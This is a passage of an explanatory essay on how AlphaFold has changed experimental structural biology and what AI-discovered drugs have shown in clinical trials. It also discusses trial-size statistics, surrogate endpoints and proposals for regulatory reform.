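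AlphaFold seems to substitute for some kinds of experiment and complement others. A prediction gives a protein's basic shape, so laboratories have less reason to measure that shape for the first time. It also makes it easier to study what AlphaFold leaves open, such as how the protein changes shape or binds to another molecule. The number of first structures did not rise, and for fully covered proteins it fell by an estimated 31% from a very low base. Mohnen and Gans treat that figure cautiously because they found part of the same downward trend before AlphaFold existed. The first structures that laboratories did produce increasingly came from proteins with a close relative whose structure had already been measured.

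This could become a problem for later AI systems, which will learn from whatever laboratories deposit now. Those systems will have plenty of data on how familiar proteins move and bind, but less on unfamiliar folds. A laboratory that measures a strange, isolated protein pays for the work, while much of the benefit goes to whoever trains the next model.

### Why the studies disagree

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*. They measured the share of structures in each deposited project that came from novel proteins. Before AlphaFold, this share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. Afterwards the decline stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than if the earlier trend had continued. The change was concentrated among proteins that AlphaFold predicts confidently and in papers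 that cite AlphaFold.

The X-ray structures in papers citing AlphaFold fitted their data less well than other X-ray structures did. The difference disappeared when structures built from data of equal resolution were compared, which suggests that researchers were using AlphaFold on harder proteins and that their work was no worse.

The two studies disagree partly because they define novelty differently. Sun and colleagues group proteins that share about 70% of their amino acids, and call a protein novel if nobody had previously deposited one from its group. Mohnen and Gans use a threshold of 50% for their groups. A protein that is 60% identical to a measured one can therefore be novel in the first study without being the first of its group in the second. It would almost certainly have a familiar fold too, since proteins that share more than 30% of their sequence nearly always have similar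 folds. Both studies could be right if laboratories have been moving to new proteins that are fairly similar to ones already measured.

The two studies also make different comparisons. Sun and colleagues compare the field with its own past and assume that the decline would have continued in a straight line. They acknowledge that laboratories reopening after the pandemic could have contributed to the change. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with one another in the same years. These differences don't fully explain why the results disagree. Sun and colleagues found the recovery among confidently predicted proteins, where Mohnen and Gans found no increase in first structures, and nobody seems to have applied both measures to the same set of proteins.

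The clearest sign of substitution comes from Qian (2026), *AI in the Lab*. According to Hill and Stein, Qian compared proteins within narrow classes and found researchers moving away from those that AlphaFold predicts with very high confidence, above 90, especially where few other scientists needed the structure. Hill and Stein's average over all proteins could easily hide this shift. Mohnen and Gans note that Qian's decline is in X-ray work. In their own data, the response to AlphaFold was clear for electron microscopy, at 68%, but too uncertain to support a conclusion for X-rays. Some substitution is to be expected where AlphaFold's predictions are best and demand for measured structures is low.

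Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who build on AlphaFold deposit experimental structures at a 45–49% higher rate than comparable structural biologists. Google DeepMind supported the work, but the lab that produced it kept full control of the analysis, according to the Innovation Growth Lab's page for *AI in Science*. Who adopts the tool is a bigger concern than the funding. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson inferred use from citations and matched researchers on their earlier records, but they say they can't rule out differences in resources or priorities. Hill and Stein cite a study by Zhengyi Yu in which highly productive structural biologists were more likely to take up AlphaFold, so at least some of the difference probably reflects people who would have deposited more anyway.

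Sun and colleagues found that about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers citing AlphaFold. Even if AlphaFold led those teams to produce 45% more structures than they otherwise would have, the archive's total would be only about 7% higher, which would be easy to miss in quarterly counts that fluctuate.

### Experiments that nobody would have run

Defenders of AlphaFold can reply that deposits are the wrong thing to count. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold*, write that its 200 million predicted structures would have taken hundreds of millions of years to solve experimentally, and that more than three million researchers have used the database. The time estimate is reasonable if one team needs a year or more for each structure. Many teams work at once, but at the whole field's pace of about 8,500 deposits a year, based on Hill and Stein's count, 200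 million structures would still take more than 20,000 years.

So nobody was ever going to measure the structures of most of these proteins. A biologist who became interested in one would usually have had to work without a structure, but can now start from a prediction that is often good enough. In that sense AlphaFold did replace experiments, though mostly ones that would never have taken place. This is the reading of the evidence most favourable to the defenders, and it fits both the steady deposits of experimental structures and the shift of research towards proteins without one. Sun and colleagues found a similar shift with different data. By 2025, among papers that draw on structural knowledge, the share about genes whose proteins had no experimental structure was about 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend.

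The benefit is smaller than the number of predictions suggests, however. Only 14% of the proteins in Hill and Stein's curated set had at least one listed paper between 2017 and 2024, so most predictions describe proteins that hardly anyone is studying. A prediction saves no laboratory time if nobody had planned to do the experiment. AlphaFold gave biologists new information to reason from, but the archive shows little sign that they spent less time on experiments.

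A new prediction often creates work for the laboratory. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had spent years studying how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Her group knew that a protein on the egg, called Bouncer, was essential, but did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure for a little-known protein, Tmem81, helped them guess that it joins two other sperm proteins in a complex that binds Bouncer. They then had to test the guess with further experiments, which confirmed it.

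Something similar may be happening well beyond proteins. Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights*. On average, the scientists said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. These are scientists' own impressions, and the survey came partly from Google, but one would expect a growing backlog if producing ideas has sped up more than testing them.

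Some laboratories now run experiments mainly to produce training data for AI. OpenBind, a British project based at the Diamond Light Source, the national X-ray facility, aims to measure how large numbers of drug-like molecules bind to proteins and to make the results available for training. AlphaFold 3 and its rivals seemed to lack this kind of data when given unfamiliar molecules. The project also partly addresses Mohnen and Gans's worry about who pays, because the purpose of its experiments is to supply data for the next model.

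## What AI-designed drugs have shown in clinical trials

AI most clearly reduces the number of experiments needed when researchers are looking for a molecule that binds to a target. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa et al., 2025) used AlphaFold to design small proteins that bind to a chosen protein. Between 10% and 100% of the designs worked, depending on the target, so a laboratory could expect at least one success for every ten designs it tested, whereas older methods often required testing thousands.

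AI also reduced the lab work needed to find mprosevir, a Covid pill that China conditionally approved in 2026. The pill blocks an enzyme that the virus needs to copy itself. Chemists at Westlake University began with 49 billion compounds, according to People's Daily's *China aprueba la comercialización del primer fármaco innovador asistido por IA* (2026). Each compound carried a DNA tag, so the chemists could mix them all with the enzyme and read the tags of those that stuck. That left just over 100 candidates. An AI model picked nine of them to make and test, and six strongly blocked the enzyme.

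Six of the nine compounds worked, which is impressive, but a laboratory chemical screen had already cut the candidates from 49 billion to about 100 before the model chose the nine. The team made only those nine, so nobody knows how many of the rejected candidates would also have worked.

The chemists then spent two years improving the best molecule. In *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* (Liu, 2026), Westlake professor Huang Jing said they trained the model on each round of results and used its predictions to plan the next. Huang said AI already makes drug discovery cheaper but has not yet transformed drug development as a whole, partly because companies tend to use it for one isolated step.

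### Why drugs fail

The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe argued more broadly in Chemistry World's *Why AlphaFold won’t revolutionise drug discovery* that a missing protein structure is rarely what holds a drug back, though he called AlphaFold's success impressive. Most drugs that fail in trials do so because acting on the target doesn't treat the disease, or because the drug causes unforeseen harm. A structure can show how a molecule fits its target, but not whether blocking that target will slow a cancer. Consistent with this, Hill and Stein found no clear rise in early drug research after AlphaFold.

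Lowe's point is weaker for toxicity than for targets. Some drugs do harm by binding to proteins other than their intended target, and a good enough predictor could check a molecule against thousands of those proteins before anyone takes it. But it would not catch harm from blocking the intended target.

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the usual pass rates for drug trials, using rough figures from the FDA, the American drug regulator. About 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% pass Phase 2 and 25–30% pass Phase 3. At those rates, if 100 drugs enter trials, about 70 reach Phase 2, 23 reach Phase 3 and six pass Phase 3.

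Estimates for Phase 3 differ widely. Ruxandra Teslo puts the average at 57.8% in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project that campaigns for more and faster trials. The table uses both figures.

| Improvement | Overall success if 27.5% pass Phase 3 | Overall success if 57.8% pass Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 13% |
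| Phase 1 rate rises from 70% to 90% | 8% | 17% |
| Phase 2 rate doubles from 33% to 66% | 13% | 27% |
| Both | 16% | 34% |

Whichever Phase 3 figure is right, the Phase 1 improvement raises overall success by less than a third, while the Phase 2 improvement doubles it. Phase 1 mostly tests whether people can tolerate the drug. Phase 2 begins to test whether it helps patients, so a badly chosen target usually shows up there. AI that picks better targets is therefore worth much more than AI that designs better-tolerated molecules.

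Higher success rates would also save a lot of experiments. By the FDA's figures, companies have to put about 16 drugs into trials to get one through them. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would cut that to eight.

### The record by late 2026

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) was an early attempt to pool the results. It counted 21 successes among 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed Phase 1, and four among ten that had completed Phase 2. The Phase 1 success rate is well above the usual rate for that phase. The Phase 2 rate is close to the usual one, but with only ten drugs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes much the same pattern, in which AI drugs tend to do better in Phase 1 but may not keep that advantage. Lowe's argument predicts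 roughly this pattern, though the numbers are too small to confirm the argument.

By November 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval was Takeda's zasocitinib, a pill for plaque psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly patches of skin. Takeda ran two main Phase 3 trials, with 693 and 1,108 people (Chovatiya, *Q&A*, 2026). After 16 weeks, 69–71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11–13% on placebo. The FDA should decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

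People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus, which discovered the drug, assessed more than 13,000 compounds using physics simulation and machine learning. Its head of research said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020.

Zasocitinib's target was not new either. The drug blocks a protein called TYK2, as does an existing psoriasis pill, deucravacitinib. In a trial comparing the two, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 13.9% on deucravacitinib (Campbell 2026, *EADV 2026*). This is a useful corrective to Lowe, because a better molecule for a good target can still make a large difference to patients.

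Rentosertib is a better test of whether AI can find a drug's target. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, credits generative AI with the molecule and the choice of target, a protein called TNIK. One of the lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. Insilico's Phase 2a trial randomly assigned 71 patients to placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo.

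That is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and early signs of benefit often fade. REC-994, a pill that the company Recursion chose with AI for a rare disease of blood vessels in the brain, showed hints of benefit in its Phase 2 trial, but Recursion dropped it in May 2025 after longer follow-up did not confirm them. VRG50635, which Verge Genomics identified with AI as a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, did not get past an early trial.

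Insilico gave rentosertib to its first Phase 3 patient in September 2026. The company plans to treat about 320 people in China for a year each and expects the main results in October 2029. Generate Biomedicines, which used AI to optimise an asthma antibody, is running two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each, with results due in late 2028 or early 2029.

Isomorphic Labs, whose IsoDDE system did so well on unfamiliar molecules, has no clinical results. In November 2026 the company announced that it had raised $5 billion (Isomorphic Labs, 2026), six months after a $2.1 billion round (Taylor, 2026). It reported good laboratory results and said its first drugs were still on their way to human trials.

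The trial results therefore come from drugs found with old tools. Nimbus identified zasocitinib before DeepMind released AlphaFold, and the Westlake team seems to have found mprosevir around the same time. Even if AI systems from 2026 pick much better targets, the improvement will take years to appear in Phase 2 and 3 results.

### Would stronger drugs pass faster?

Amodei expects clinical trials to speed up. He thinks they are slow in large part because they have to measure carefully whether drugs that barely work are worth taking. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so weighing the benefit against the harm takes a huge trial. When a treatment works very well, approval is quicker. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He imagines each drug taking about a year from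 start to finish, with many drugs in trials at once.

The statistics of trials support part of this. Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo, and the drug improves the average patient by *d* standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between patients. With *n* people in each group, chance alone makes the difference between the two averages vary by about √(2/*n*). Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the conventional 5% threshold, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 times that chance variation. Solving *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) gives

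*n* ≈ 16/*d*²

Making a drug four times as effective cuts the trial to a sixteenth of the size, from 400 people per group for a weak drug (*d* = 0.2) to 25 for a strong one (*d* = 0.8).

By the same rule, Insilico's early trial, with 18 people per group, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.94 standard deviations or larger, which very few drugs achieve. If Insilico splits its 320 Phase 3 patients evenly between drug and placebo, that trial can detect an effect about a third as large.

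But companies also run trials for reasons other than detecting a benefit. For yes-or-no outcomes such as clear skin, the rule becomes *n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/Δ², where *p* is the average success rate across both groups and Δ is the difference between the two groups' rates. If 70% of patients get clear skin on zasocitinib and 12% on placebo, about a dozen people per group are enough to show that the drug works, but Takeda's two trials had 1,801 people in total.

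Takeda's trials were so large partly because the company had to look for side effects. If none of 1,500 people on a drug has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 500. Making the drug more effective doesn't reduce the number of people needed to detect side effects. Doctors also want to know how a new drug compares with existing ones, and that difference is usually smaller than the difference from placebo. Showing that zasocitinib clears skin completely more often than deucravacitinib takes about 60 people per group, five times as many as the comparison with placebo.

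Even a very effective treatment can need a large trial. Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine prevented about 95% of cases, but its trial enrolled more than 43,000 people. The companies needed that many to see 170 cases, because most people would not have caught Covid during those months anyway. The trial finished quickly because the virus was spreading fast and the companies could recruit so many people.

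### Waiting for the outcome

Teslo's main reply to Amodei is that a drug's chance of success is separate from the speed of its trial. However good the drug is, somebody has to recruit patients, ship the drug to hospitals and wait to see how the patients respond.

The Phase 3 trials of two AI drugs differ greatly in length. Mprosevir's trial had 1,350 people and ran for 14 weeks in 2023, according to its registry entry, *Phase III Clinical Study Evaluating the Efficacy and Safety of WPV01*. People with mild Covid usually recover within days or weeks, so the researchers didn't have to wait long. Rentosertib's trial has less than a quarter as many people but should take about three years. Treatment takes one of those years, and recruitment probably takes much of the rest.

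Bureaucracy matters as well. China approved mprosevir nearly three years after the Phase 3 trial ended, and slow biology can hardly explain that gap.

Teslo uses the example of osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile, to show that better predictions alone may not bring more drugs. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs in rats with their ovaries removed, and the results predict the human response unusually well. As a result, 83.7% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a Phase 3 trial usually needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, lasts three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

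Osteoporosis already has cheap generic treatments, which probably also discourage investors. But the example shows that a very good test before human trials doesn't make the trials quick or cheap.

A stronger drug could be tested on fewer people. Suppose that 3% of untreated patients break a hip within three years. To show that a drug prevents half of those fractures, a trial needs about 1,600 people per group. If the drug prevents 90% of them, the trial needs about 360 per group but still lasts three years. A company could enrol more people and follow each for less time, which is how the vaccine makers finished so fast. That works poorly when the drug takes years to change the disease, as a drug against ageing might.

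The wait also affects which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research. For blood cancers, the FDA nearly always accepts an early sign of benefit in place of survival data, while for solid tumours it does so about half the time. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner would raise investment by 7–23%. If AI makes drugs better but trials stay slow, companies may put even more of their money into diseases where results come quickly.

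Teslo also argues that better drug design would not make trials a formality. Large late trials mainly confirm that a drug works, but small early ones show researchers how it behaves in the human body and how the disease responds. Most AI systems for drug development were trained mainly on data from cells in dishes and animals, which are imperfect guides to people. To predict human results with near-certainty, they would need much more human data. She therefore wants researchers to run more early trials and to start them sooner. In Australia, an ethics committee can approve most early trials without waiting for the national regulator, and people in the industry told her that patients there get their first doses about twice as fast as in the United States.

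### Replacing parts of the trial

Amodei made more specific proposals in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process. He expects AI to increase the number of drug candidates and overwhelm that process unless regulators change it. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI methods in place of particular tests, so that companies can use the methods as soon as they work.

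Some of his suggestions would remove experiments. For example, if AI could predict toxicity reliably, companies might not have to test each drug on several animal species. Others would make human trials smaller. Better dose predictions would leave fewer doses to compare, and a "synthetic control arm" would use data on other patients in place of some or all of the placebo group. Replacing the whole placebo group could halve the number of people recruited for a trial with two equal groups. However, those other patients may differ from the new ones in ways nobody recorded, a problem that random assignment protects against.

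His proposal for surrogate endpoints comes closest to answering Teslo. A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about, as bone density predicts fractures. A good one might shorten a three-year trial to months. Teslo wants more of them too, and agrees that AI could help find them.

Before regulators can rely on a surrogate endpoint, they need to know that drugs which improve it also improve the real outcome, and only trials that measured both can show that. The news outlet Transformer calls this "a bit circular", because AI could help make trials faster, but the data needed to do that would have to come from trials run at today's speed.

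Old trials can help test whether a surrogate measure such as bone density predicts patients' outcomes, since many recorded both. Researchers spent 12 years trying to get the FDA to accept bone density as an endpoint. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow, opaque approval process more than any gap in the science. AI could plausibly shorten some of that work, though Lowe doubts that anyone can clean up and organise all old biomedical records.

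A surrogate that works for existing drugs can also fail for a new kind of drug. Riggs and colleagues (1990) found in *Effect of Fluoride Treatment on the Fracture Rate in Postmenopausal Women with Osteoporosis* that fluoride raised bone density in the spine by about a third over four years. But the women who took it did not have significantly fewer spinal fractures, and they broke more bones elsewhere. Amodei hopes AI will invent entirely new kinds of treatment, and past trials would be least reliable for judging which surrogates to trust for those treatments.
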